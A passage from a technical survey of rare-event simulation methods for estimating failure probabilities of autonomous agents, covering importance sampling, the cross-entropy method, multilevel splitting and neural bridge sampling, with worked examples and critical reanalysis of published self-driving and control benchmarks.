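| 6 | 98% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

Centring the proposal at 4 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 7,000. Moving it further out produces more failures but a worse estimate. Most of $p$ comes from values just above 4, and a proposal centred at 8 seldom produces them, so the estimate depends on a few runs with large weights. The share of runs that fail is therefore a poor measure of a proposal's quality.

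### A second region that the proposal misses

Now suppose the agent also fails below $-4$, which doubles $p$ to $6.3\times10^{-5}$. The tester doesn't know this and keeps the proposal centred at 4. A draw below $-4$ is more than eight standard deviations from the centre and has a probability of $6\times10^{-16}$. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 failures, all above 4, and gets an estimate of about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. This is half the true value, but the standard error calculated from the runs is only about 7 percent of the estimate.

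The support condition holds, so the estimate is right on average. But half of that average comes from runs that will never happen in practice, each with a weight of tens of billions. The true relative variance per run is about $10^{15}$, compared with 16,000 for naive Monte Carlo. The variance calculated from the sample is only about 4.5 because it includes only the runs that took place.

The estimate can be too low by much more than half. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) analyse this example with failures above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, for any $k$ between 0 and 3. They prove that for any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone and the apparent error stays small. If $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.75$, the agent also fails below $-3$, which is far more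 likely than a value above 4. The estimate is then about 44 times too low, but the apparent error is still 7 percent.

Testers often stop sampling once the estimated variance is small enough. A small estimated variance is necessary for a good estimate, but it is not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which testers following this rule will probably have stopped, whatever the base distribution and the proposal are. Some problems need far more runs than that for an accurate estimate. The number in their proof is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof establishes only a point of principle. But they also show the problem in a small example that uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated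 error was small from early on and gave a false impression of the actual error.

### The cross-entropy method

In the examples above, somebody already knew where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method learns this from simulations. The tester picks a family of distributions $P_\theta$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal $P^*$ (the distribution with density $q^*$) in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

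$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta) = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)<\gamma\}\,\log p_\theta(X)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a maximum-likelihood fit to the failures. Minimising this divergence reduces the number of runs needed, which Chatterjee and Diaconis show is roughly $e^{D(P^*\|P_\theta)}$, as long as the logarithm of the density ratio doesn't vary too much among failures. For naive Monte Carlo this formula gives $1/p$.

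At the start there are no failures to fit, so the method works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of settings from the current proposal, which is $P_0$ in the first round, and run the agent on them.
2. Find the score that separates the most dangerous share $\rho$ of the runs, typically 1 to 20 percent, from the rest. Use it as a temporary threshold, or use $\gamma$ itself once the score falls below $\gamma$.
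3. Weight each run below the temporary threshold by $p_0/p_\theta$, fit the family to these weighted runs, and make the result the new proposal.
4. Repeat until the proposal stops improving, then draw a fresh sample from it to estimate $p$.

For the agent that fails only above 4, let the family be normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be 10 percent. With large batches, the most dangerous tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28 and averages 1.75, so the second batch comes from a normal distribution centred at 1.75. The most dangerous tenth of the second batch lies above 3.04, with a weighted average of 3.32, which becomes the centre for the third batch. More than a tenth of the third batch lies above 4, so the method uses the real threshold and moves the centre to 4.23, where it stays. This proposal is as good as the one centred at 4.

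Letting the method adjust the standard deviation as well would make the variance of the estimate infinite. Values above 4 bunch together just past the threshold, so the best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Any standard deviation below about 0.71 gives infinite variance, because the distribution's tail then falls off too quickly relative to that of $P_0$. Most estimates would still be close, because values above 5 account for only about 1 percent of $p$. But occasionally a run would get an enormous weight, and the calculated standard error would be unreliable.

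### The 2018 highway tests

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to their simulated stretch of Interstate 80, with a $P_0$ partly learned from highway videos. They tested two driving policies. One relies mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other also feeds camera images to a neural network that outputs driving commands. Simulating the camera policy took about 15 times as long, so they tuned the method on the lidar policy and kept the same $\rho$ of 1 percent for the camera policy.

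They report about 500 dimensions, though the parameters they list add up to 428. The method learned its proposal over 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each for the lidar policy, and 20 rounds of 1,000 for the camera policy. Each estimate then used 100,000 new runs for the lidar policy and 50,000 for the camera policy. The table gives the estimates of $p$ in units of $10^{-5}$, with standard errors.

| Policy | Threshold (seconds) | Cross-entropy | Same number of ordinary runs | 1.3 million ordinary runs |
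|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10 ± 3.2 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
| Lidar | 0.19 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 | 133 ± 3 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11 ± 4.6 | not run |
| Camera | 0.23 | 13 ± 2.9 | 21 ± 6.2 | not run |
| Camera | 0.24 | 19 ± 3.1 | 43 ± 9.0 | not run |
| Camera | 0.25 | 45 ± 14 | 68 ± 11 | not run |

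O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo. The factor was 3 to 10 for the lidar policy and reached 18 for the camera policy. These gains are small compared with the one-dimensional example, where the proposal raised the failure rate from 1 in 31,600 to 1 in 2. At the strictest lidar threshold, 100,000 ordinary runs contain about one failure on average, so even a tenfold increase would produce only about twelve.

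They also report that the variance for the lidar policy fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. The standard errors in the table imply smaller gains, from none at 0.20 seconds to a factor of about 4 at 0.15. These comparisons leave out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal for the lidar policy. An ordinary sample of 600,000 runs would have given a smaller standard error at all four lidar thresholds. For the camera policy, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method does better than ordinary sampling at the three stricter thresholds if its standard errors are right.

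There is some reason to doubt the cross-entropy estimates. In seven of the eight rows, they are lower than the best ordinary estimate. In two of those rows, lidar at 0.19 and camera at 0.24, the gap is about 2.5 times the combined standard error. The rows for each policy use the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent shortfalls would be, and it could be chance. But we would expect the same pattern if the proposals undersampled some kinds of failure.

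The proposal also gives no gain at the mildest thresholds, because it targets more severe events. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) contains an extreme example. A proposal centred at 2.33 cuts the variance of the estimated probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 by a factor of about 37, but it multiplies the variance of the estimated mean by 1,433. A tester who wants the whole curve $p(\gamma)$ may therefore need several proposals.

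The learned proposal is useful to engineers even when the estimate is imprecise. Under this proposal, the other cars boxed in the car under test, the cars behind it drove 20 percent faster, and the drivers switched lanes and braked hard more often.

### Why the search space was small

O'Kelly and colleagues tightly limited how the proposal distribution could differ from the original. They let the mean of each of the 404 driver weights shift by at most 0.01 and kept the weights' covariance fixed. For starting positions, angles and speeds, they allowed the Beta(2,2) distribution to be replaced with any Beta distribution whose two parameters lay between 1.5 and 7.

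One reason was realism, since large changes to the driver network would produce driving that no longer looks human. The main reason was numerical. In many dimensions the weight is a product of many ratios, and small shifts add up. Suppose $X$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the proposal shifts the mean of each one by $\delta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(X)^2\big] = e^{d\delta^2}.$$

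With $d = 404$ and a shift of 0.1, this is 57. With a shift of 0.2 it is ten million, although the difference between the two shifts is too small to notice in any single coordinate. If most coordinates are unrelated to the failure, shifting them adds noise to the weights without producing more failures.

The limits don't guarantee a finite variance. Near zero, the Beta(2,2) density is proportional to $u$, and a Beta proposal with first parameter $a$ is proportional to $u^{a-1}$. The integrand of the variance is then proportional to $u^{3-a}$, so the variance is infinite for $a \ge 4$ if the agent can fail at settings near zero. The same is true of the second parameter near one. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the learned distributions of the starting conditions had half the variance of the originals, and within their limits a Beta distribution that narrow must have at least one parameter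 above 4. The standard errors in the table may therefore be less reliable than they look.

Yang, He and colleagues deal with high dimension by applying importance sampling to fewer variables. In their overtaking scenario, ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second involves more than a thousand variables. They change the sampling probabilities only at critical moments, when another car could make a dangerous manoeuvre, and leave everything else at its natural frequency. The weight is then a product of a few ratios instead of hundreds. Choosing the critical moments requires some prior idea of how the agent behaves. Failures that start at other moments are still weighted correctly, but they occur no more often in testing than in normal driving.

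### An upper bound from a learned set

A proposal distribution that misses a failure region gives too low an estimate of the failure probability, which makes the agent look safer than it is. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) aims for an upper bound on that probability instead.

The starting point is an older theory of which proposals are safe. For a normal $P_0$, one can divide the failures into regions and find the most likely failure in each, called a dominating point. In the example with failures above 4 and below $-4$, the dominating points are 4 and $-4$. A proposal that mixes normal distributions centred at all the dominating points is efficient. With half the draws from each distribution, the relative variance in that example is again 4.5. Leaving out a single dominating point can ruin the estimate, and nobody has a list of these points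 for a black-box agent.

Arief and colleagues therefore add an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. They measure each environment parameter so that larger values are more extreme. If the agent fails in one setting, they assume it also fails in every setting that is at least as extreme in all parameters. This implies that an agent that is safe in one setting is safe in every milder one. For example, a car that stops in time when the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road will also stop in time when the braking is gentler and the road is drier. So each safe run shows that the agent is safe throughout a box of settings, with the mildest possible setting at one corner and the tested setting at the opposite corner.

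Everything outside these boxes forms a set $\bar S$ that must contain every failure, so

$$p \le P_0(X \in \bar S).$$

Estimating the right-hand side requires no further simulation of the agent, because a computer can check directly whether a setting is in $\bar S$ and can find all the dominating points of $\bar S$. But a union of boxes has a jagged edge with many corners, and each corner may need its own component in the proposal. Arief and colleagues smooth the edge by training a neural network to separate safe runs from failures. They then tighten its criterion for safety until every setting it classes as safe lies inside the boxes. The smoothed set is slightly larger than $\bar S$ and still contains every failure, but it has far fewer dominating points.

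They tried this on a problem with two parameters and two dominating points, where they could calculate the answer. A cross-entropy method restricted to a single normal distribution found only one of the two points. Its estimate was about 50 percent too low over the whole range they tested, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5 percent. A cross-entropy method with a mixture of two normal distributions did well, but choosing it requires knowing that there are two regions. The network's bounds were correct throughout, even though the network had learned from the runs of the single-normal method. The jagged set gave upper bounds up to a hundred times looser.

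In a second test, a simulated car followed another for 60 seconds while the leader changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, giving 15 parameters. The jagged set had 5,644 dominating points, and the smoothed set had 42. The true crash probability is unknown because naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes, but the upper and lower bounds were consistent with each other.

The guarantee depends on monotonicity, which many agents violate. The hypothetical truck planner described earlier, for example, can fail at a moderate sensor error and be safe at a larger one. Finding a safe run that is more extreme in every parameter than some failure disproves the assumption, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it holds.

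The boxes also shrink quickly as parameters are added. If the parameters are independent, a safe run drawn from $P_0$ clears a second draw with probability $2^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions. That is about 1 in 33,000 for 15 parameters and 1 in $10^{128}$ for the 426 parameters of the OpenPilot test. Testers can deliberately choose much more extreme runs, but with hundreds of parameters the bound would probably still be close to 1.

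### Keeping some ordinary tests in the proposal

A simpler precaution needs no assumption about the agent. Hesterberg recommends drawing a share $\lambda$ of the tests from $P_0$ itself and the rest from a more aggressive distribution $q_0$:

$$q(x) = \lambda\, p_0(x) + (1-\lambda)\, q_0(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

No weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, so the variance is finite and at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of naive Monte Carlo. Hesterberg usually sets $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. When $q_0$ is good, this safeguard adds little variance. With failures only above 4 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the relative variance per run rises from 4.5 to about 5.1.

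But this mixture doesn't find the failures that $q_0$ misses any faster than naive Monte Carlo. Suppose the agent fails on both sides and $q_0$ covers only the upper one. Of 1,000 runs, about 100 come from $P_0$, and the chance that any of them falls below $-4$ is 0.3 percent. So the tester nearly always still reports half the true probability, with a small apparent error. If such a failure does turn up, it has a weight of nearly 10, and the tester will see the estimate jump to about 0.01, roughly 160 times the true value.

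Newer methods are designed to spread the proposal over several regions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains a mixture of flexible distributions with a penalty that pushes its components apart, so that they don't all concentrate on the same failures. During training, some tests are also drawn from a broad distribution to look for other regions. But the final estimate uses only the learned mixture, so it can still miss a region that wasn't found during training.

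### What the diagnostics can miss

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size. *Advances in Importance Sampling* gives it as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar w_i^2},$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the weight of run $i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. As *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains, it equals $N$ if all weights are the same and 1 if a single run has all the weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, find that its derivation involves so many assumptions and approximations that it is hard to regard it as even a reasonable approximation of what it is supposed to measure.

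The effective sample size can mislead in both directions when the goal is to estimate a failure probability. If failures occur only above 4 and the proposal is centred there, 1,000 runs typically have an effective sample size below ten, because a few safe runs have huge weights. The estimate is still excellent, because safe runs contribute nothing to it. The effective sample size of the failing runs alone is about 180. It would also be about 180 if the agent failed below $-4$ as well, even though the estimate would then be too low, because failures missing from the sample have no weights to include.

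Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, but they also give a counterexample. The base distribution puts just over half its probability on one of a million points, and the tester samples every point with equal probability. After 10,000 draws the tester has probably never hit the special point, so all the weights are equal and the check looks perfect.

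*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) introduces a count of how many mixture components cover different regions. It detects when components have collapsed onto the same region, which the effective sample size misses. The tester can then move a redundant component, but the count doesn't show whether there is another region to move it to.

Comparing the result with ordinary runs at a milder threshold is more informative. In the two-sided example, about 46 of 1,000 ordinary runs fall above 2 or below $-2$, while sampling from the proposal centred at 4 gives an estimate of about half that. The difference is large enough to show that the estimate leaves out one side. Like extrapolation from near misses, this check works only if the severe failures have milder versions in the same region.

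### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

Bounded weights also make it possible to calculate an upper bound on $p$ that is valid for a fixed number of runs, even if the proposal misses a region. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does this for sets of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. The proposal is a mixture of $P_0$ and a distribution concentrated on a learned failure region. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

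$$p \;\le\; \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3\lambda(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted failures. The tester has to fix the proposal before drawing the $N$ runs. The last term allows for failures that the runs didn't include.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor, a million importance-sampled runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, while a million ordinary runs gave 0.0143. Both bounds had a confidence level of 99.9999 percent, and the true value was about 0.0137. Importance sampling also converged faster in a test of adaptive cruise control. But the failure rates in both tests were about 1 percent, which is high enough to estimate well by counting failures in ordinary runs.

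For rare failures the last term dominates. At 95 percent confidence it is about $8.6/(\lambda N)$, which is at least $8.6/N$, whereas $N$ ordinary runs with no failures give a bound of $3/N$. In the two-sided example with 1,000 runs and $\lambda = 0.1$, the new bound is 0.086, which is correct but about 1,400 times the true value. Bounding a $p$ of $10^{-5}$ this way would take more runs than the 300,000 failure-free runs that naive Monte Carlo needs.

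A cleverer formula could improve on the $3/N$ bound by at most a factor of six if it has to hold for every agent. Suppose the possible settings are divided into $2N$ equally likely groups, and the agent always fails in one group and never in the others, so that $p = 1/(2N)$. A tester with $N$ runs can visit at most half the groups, so for any search method there is some group that the tester has at least a 50 percent chance of missing. If the failures are in that group, the tester will see no failure at least half the time. A 95 percent bound that holds for every agent therefore can't be below $1/(2N)$ after $N$ safe runs. To certify a much lower probability, the tester has to assume something about where the failures are, as Arief and colleagues do with monotonicity.

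## Multilevel splitting: reaching rare failures through less severe ones

In multilevel splitting, the tester takes the most dangerous runs from an ordinary sample, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with the copies until they include failures. Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't require a proposal distribution with a known density, or weights, which become unstable when there are hundreds of environment parameters. Structural engineers call their version subset simulation.

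### A product of larger probabilities

Choose a series of falling levels for the safety score, $\infty = L_0 > L_1 > \dots > L_K = \gamma$. A run that scores below one level also scores below every higher one, so

$$P_0(f(X)<L_k) = P_0(f(X)<L_{k-1})\;P_0\big(f(X)<L_k \mid f(X)<L_{k-1}\big).$$

Applying this at every level gives

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_0\big(f(X)<L_k \mid f(X)<L_{k-1}\big).$$

Zuev illustrates the product with a coin. The chance of $m$ heads in a row is $1/2^m$, but given that the tosses so far were all heads, the next one is heads with probability 1/2. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but estimating each conditional probability of 1/2 takes far fewer than a million attempts.

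With an agent, nobody knows in advance where to put the levels or how to draw runs that already score below one of them. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it goes. In the version that Norden and colleagues used on OpenPilot, the tester first draws $N$ settings from $P_0$, runs the agent on each, and then repeats these steps:

1. Sort the runs by safety score.
2. Set the next level at the score that separates the safest share $\delta$ of the runs from the rest, or at $\gamma$ if that is higher.
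3. Multiply the running estimate of $p$ by the share of runs below the level, and stop if the level is $\gamma$.
4. Discard the safest share $\delta$ and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Move each copy to a new setting with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

An exact copy adds no information, so the last step matters most. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a random walk that, if it continues for long enough, visits settings in proportion to a chosen distribution. Here that distribution is $P_0$ restricted to scores below the current level. If the parameters are independent standard normals, one suitable move is

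$$x' = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;x + s z,$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw from $P_0$ and $s$, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the move. This formula turns a standard normal $x$ into another standard normal, so the walk respects $P_0$. The tester runs the agent on $x'$ and accepts the move if the score is below the level. Otherwise the copy stays at $x$. Either way, the attempt costs one simulation.

Suppose $X$ is a single standard normal number and the agent fails when $X$ exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of $10^{-6}$. If a tenth of the runs survive each round, the levels are near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and no round depends on an event rarer than one run in ten.

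Subset simulation copies survivors slightly differently. In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), each survivor starts a Markov chain, and the states of all the chains form the next population. If a tenth survive, each chain has ten states.

Tied scores need care in either version. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) tests a program that discards a fixed number of runs even when more are tied at the level. When the true probability was $1.2\times10^{-10}$, the program's estimates averaged $1.4\times10^{-12}$. Safety scores are often tied, for example when a tester caps the time to collision at 10 seconds.

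### One failure in a million, worked out

Each level is a small naive Monte Carlo problem. If a share $p_k$ of $N$ runs survives, the relative variance of that share is $(1-p_k)/(p_kN)$. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) explains that these terms approximately add up over the levels if one ignores the dependence between rounds.

For $p = 10^{-6}$, if half the runs survive each round, splitting needs $\log(10^{-6})/\log(0.5) \approx 20$ levels. Each level adds $1/N$ to the squared relative error, for a total of $20/N$, so a relative error of 10 percent requires 2,000 starting runs. If a tenth survive, splitting needs only 6 levels, but each adds $9/N$, for a total of $54/N$, and the same precision requires 5,400 starting runs. The last column counts every simulation, with ten attempted moves for each copy.

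| Share kept per round | Levels | Relative variance | Starting runs for a 10% error | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 131 | $14.6/N$ | 1,460 | 190,000 |
| 50% | 20 | $20/N$ | 2,000 | 190,000 |
| 10% | 6 | $54/N$ | 5,400 | 250,000 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | none | $10^6/N$ | 100 million | 100 million |

The share of runs kept each round hardly affects the total number of moves, but it does affect the waiting time, because each round has to finish before the next can start. Keeping 90 percent means about 1,300 moves in sequence. Keeping half means about 190, with more copies moving at once, so a tester with many machines will prefer to discard more runs per round.

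Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, worked out the limit in which the algorithm discards only a few runs at a time. With natural logarithms, the relative variance is then about $\log(1/p)/N$, the same as with the ideal guide, and the number of draws needed for a relative error $\varepsilon$ is about

$$\frac{(\log p)^2 + \log(1/p)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

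for naive Monte Carlo. At $p = 10^{-6}$ and a 10 percent error, this is 20,500 draws against 100 million. At $p = 10^{-9}$ it is 45,000 against 100 billion. Making failures a thousand times rarer roughly doubles the work.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* finds that, for large samples, choosing the levels during the run gives the same variance as fixing them in advance at the best possible positions, which are evenly spaced in probability.

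These formulas assume that every new draw is independent and comes exactly from $P_0$ below the current level. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption "a severe limitation". A Markov chain meets it only in the limit of infinitely many moves. After ten moves, a copy may still be very close to its parent, in which case 1,000 runs carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones. A chain mixes well if its state soon stops depending on where it started. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) notes that the efficiency and accuracy of subset simulation can depend strongly on how well the chain mixes.

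### Splitting a run partway through

Some simulators allow exact draws. López and Azarbahram study failures of wireless networks, which develop in stages. When a simulated network first crosses a level, they save the simulator's complete state and run several continuations from it, each with fresh random numbers. Each continuation is an exact sample of what could happen next, so the method needs no Markov chain.

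The simulator has to be able to stop a run and restart it from the same point, and randomness has to enter during the run. If the starting positions and the weather alone decide the outcome, every continuation ends like the original run.

López and Azarbahram fix their levels in advance so that each one has a practical meaning, such as degraded service or a missed recovery deadline. But one step may turn out to be very unlikely, and if no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they keep starting continuations until a set number $S$ have crossed. Stopping on a success biases the estimate upwards by about $(1-p_k)/S$ at each level. With six levels, $p_k = 0.1$ and $S = 100$, the total bias is about 5.5 percent. Errors also accumulate across levels, so a level with only four crossings adds an error of nearly 50 percent, however precise the others are.

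### How much splitting helped on OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues ran adaptive splitting seven times on OpenPilot, starting with 450 runs each time. They compared it with naive Monte Carlo using the same number of simulations. For times to collision below 0.1 seconds, which occur in about one run in 10,000, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10.

This gain is believable, since the ideal formulas predict a factor of about 12 at that probability with ten moves per copy. But seven estimates are too few to determine the variance precisely. If the estimates are roughly normal and the variance of naive Monte Carlo is known exactly, a measured factor of 10 is compatible with a true factor anywhere from 2 to 24.

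Norden and colleagues gained much more from a second stage, in which they trained a normalising flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms draws from a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, into draws that resemble its training data. Each step is reversible, so a computer can calculate the density of each draw, and the flow can therefore be used as a proposal for importance sampling.

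The flow produced about a thousand times as many failures as naive Monte Carlo at the 0.1-second threshold, and its estimates had about a hundredth of the variance. Norden and colleagues made the comparison fair by allowing naive Monte Carlo as many simulations as the flow and the splitting stage used together. With a hundredfold reduction in variance, estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a 10 percent error takes about 10,000 runs instead of a million.

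However, the flow learns only from failures that splitting has found. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and how well the Markov chain mixes limit what splitting finds. If splitting misses a kind of failure, the flow will rarely produce it, and the variance measured from the flow's draws will look small for the same reason as in the two-sided example of importance sampling.

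### Smooth barriers and gradients

Sinha and colleagues designed neural bridge sampling to move through the levels more efficiently. Ordinary splitting treats a level as a wall: a run just above it has weight zero, and a run just below it has full weight. Neural bridge sampling replaces the wall with a slope. Its intermediate distributions $P_k$ have densities proportional to

$$\rho_k(x) = p_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(f(x)-\gamma,\,0)\big).$$

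A failing run keeps its full weight. A safe run loses more weight the further its score is above the threshold. On the rocket's 15-metre pad, a landing 10 metres from the centre is 5 metres short of failure, so its weight is multiplied by 0.37 when $\beta_k = 0.2$ and by 0.007 when $\beta_k = 1$. With $\beta_0 = 0$ the distribution is $P_0$, and as $\beta_k$ grows it approaches $P_0$ restricted to failures.

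The slope lets the method use the gradient of $f$, which a wall doesn't. Sinha and colleagues move their samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This technique treats a setting as the position of a ball on a landscape, gives the ball a random push, and proposes the place it has rolled to a short time later. The height of the landscape is

$$-\log p_0(x) + \beta_k \max(f(x)-\gamma,\,0).$$

The first term pulls the ball back towards ordinary settings, and the second pulls it towards failure. A larger $\beta_k$ gives the second term more influence. Rolling covers more ground than random steps that use the same amount of computation. A final step accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in calculating the ball's path.

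An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Sinha and colleagues objected that the landscape has a kink where $f(x) = \gamma$, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is normally used on smooth landscapes. The reviewer asked them not to deploy the algorithm on anything safety-critical. Sinha and colleagues answer in an appendix that the samples still approach the right distribution, because a random draw almost never lands exactly on the kink and the acceptance step corrects the remaining errors. They seem right about the long run, but the kink can still cause more rejected moves, and they don't say how long the chain has to be.

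### Estimating the ratios

Let $Z_k = \int \rho_k(x)\,dx$ be the normalising constant of the $k$-th distribution, the number that $\rho_k$ must be divided by to make it a probability density. Since $Z_0 = 1$,

$$p = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}\right) P_K(f(X)<\gamma).$$

If hard cutoffs replace the gradual slopes, $Z_k$ is the probability of scoring below $L_k$ and each ratio is one of the earlier conditional probabilities, so splitting is a special case.

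One could estimate a ratio from the samples of $P_{k-1}$ alone, by averaging $\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}$. Bridge sampling uses the samples from both distributions:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_{k-1}}\!\big[\sqrt{\rho_k(X)/\rho_{k-1}(X)}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\!\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(X)/\rho_k(X)}\,\big]}.$$

The numerator equals $\int\!\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\rho_k}\,dx$ divided by $Z_{k-1}$, and the denominator is the same integral divided by $Z_k$, so the integral cancels.

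How well this works depends on the overlap

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Z_{k-1}Z_k}}\int\!\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\,\rho_k}\;dx,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For a single ratio and large independent samples, the mean-square relative error is $\frac{2}{N}(1/G^2-1)$. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 4 apart have $G = 0.135$, which gives an error of $107/N$. Subtracting 4 from every draw of the second distribution makes the two identical and the error zero. The shift is harmless because it doesn't change the normalising constant.

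Real distributions differ by more than a shift, so Sinha and colleagues train a normalising flow for each one that maps its samples to something close to a standard normal. This step, called warping, makes the distributions resemble each other. Training the flows takes no extra simulations, but calculating the ratios afterwards does, because it requires evaluating $f$ at new points. Warping also helps Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves more easily through a round distribution than through a thin, curved one.

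### The error bound and its conditions

If $1/G^2 \le D$ for every neighbouring pair of distributions, Sinha and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\hat p}{p}-1\right)^2\right] \le \frac{2KD}{N}$$

up to terms that become negligible as $N$ grows. The number of distributions $K$ grows like $\log(1/p)$, as in ordinary splitting. Both the proof and the bound assume a large $N$ and enough moves for the samples to be independent draws from each $P_k$. The proof for the warped version also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues admit is difficult to ensure with deep networks.

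The published settings let us partly assess how tight the bound is and how it compares with the experiments. Sinha and colleagues choose each $\beta_k$ so that the next ratio is about 0.3 (or larger, in the last step). No run gains weight from one distribution to the next, so $1/G^2$ can't exceed $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ before warping. On Mountain Car, the toy problem with the weak engine, they used 10 intermediate distributions and 1,000 samples, so the bound is $2\times10/(0.3\times1000) \approx 0.067$.

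The version without warping had a measured error of 0.39, nearly six times the bound. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only ten trials. The theorem is correct, so its conditions must not have been met, probably because of poor mixing. A user who relied on the bound would have expected a typical error of at most 26 percent, but the typical error was 62 percent.

### The six test problems

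Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six problems, repeating each estimate ten times with about 70,000 to 110,000 simulations. The table shows mean-square relative errors, so 0.01 means a typical error of 10 percent and 1 means 100 percent. The "ideal" columns come from the formulas for naive Monte Carlo and for splitting with perfect mixing, using the published numbers of runs. For the two racing agents, the measured values include only the variance because the reference probabilities are uncertain.

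| Problem | Naive, ideal | Naive, measured | Splitting, ideal | Splitting, measured | Bridge without warping | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 parameters | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Mountain Car | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket1 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket2 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
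| AttentionAgentRacer | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.014 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling has the lowest error in every row. Its error is lower than the ideal figure for naive Monte Carlo by a factor of about 490 on the synthetic problem, 47 on Rocket1 and 2 on AttentionAgentRacer. Its lead over the other rare-event methods is small on the rockets, where ten trials are too few to reliably distinguish 0.010 from 0.013.

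On Mountain Car, splitting had a mean-square error of 0.54 and naive Monte Carlo had 0.24, but the gap was partly luck. With 101,000 runs and $p = 1.6\times10^{-5}$, a tester expects only 1.6 failures per trial, and the exact mean-square error of naive Monte Carlo is 0.62. Ten trials happened to give a much lower figure. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that splitting is worse than naive Monte Carlo on this problem, but it does show that splitting gained little or nothing.

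The measured error of splitting is between 1.1 and 2.4 times its ideal on the synthetic problem and the rockets, 42 times on Mountain Car, and 60 to 75 times on the racing game. The number of parameters doesn't explain these differences, since the rockets have 100 and Mountain Car has 2. Sinha and colleagues attribute the Mountain Car result to the irregular failing region, which the chains move through poorly. They give no separate explanation for the racing game, but either poor mixing or a score that ranks safe races badly could explain it.

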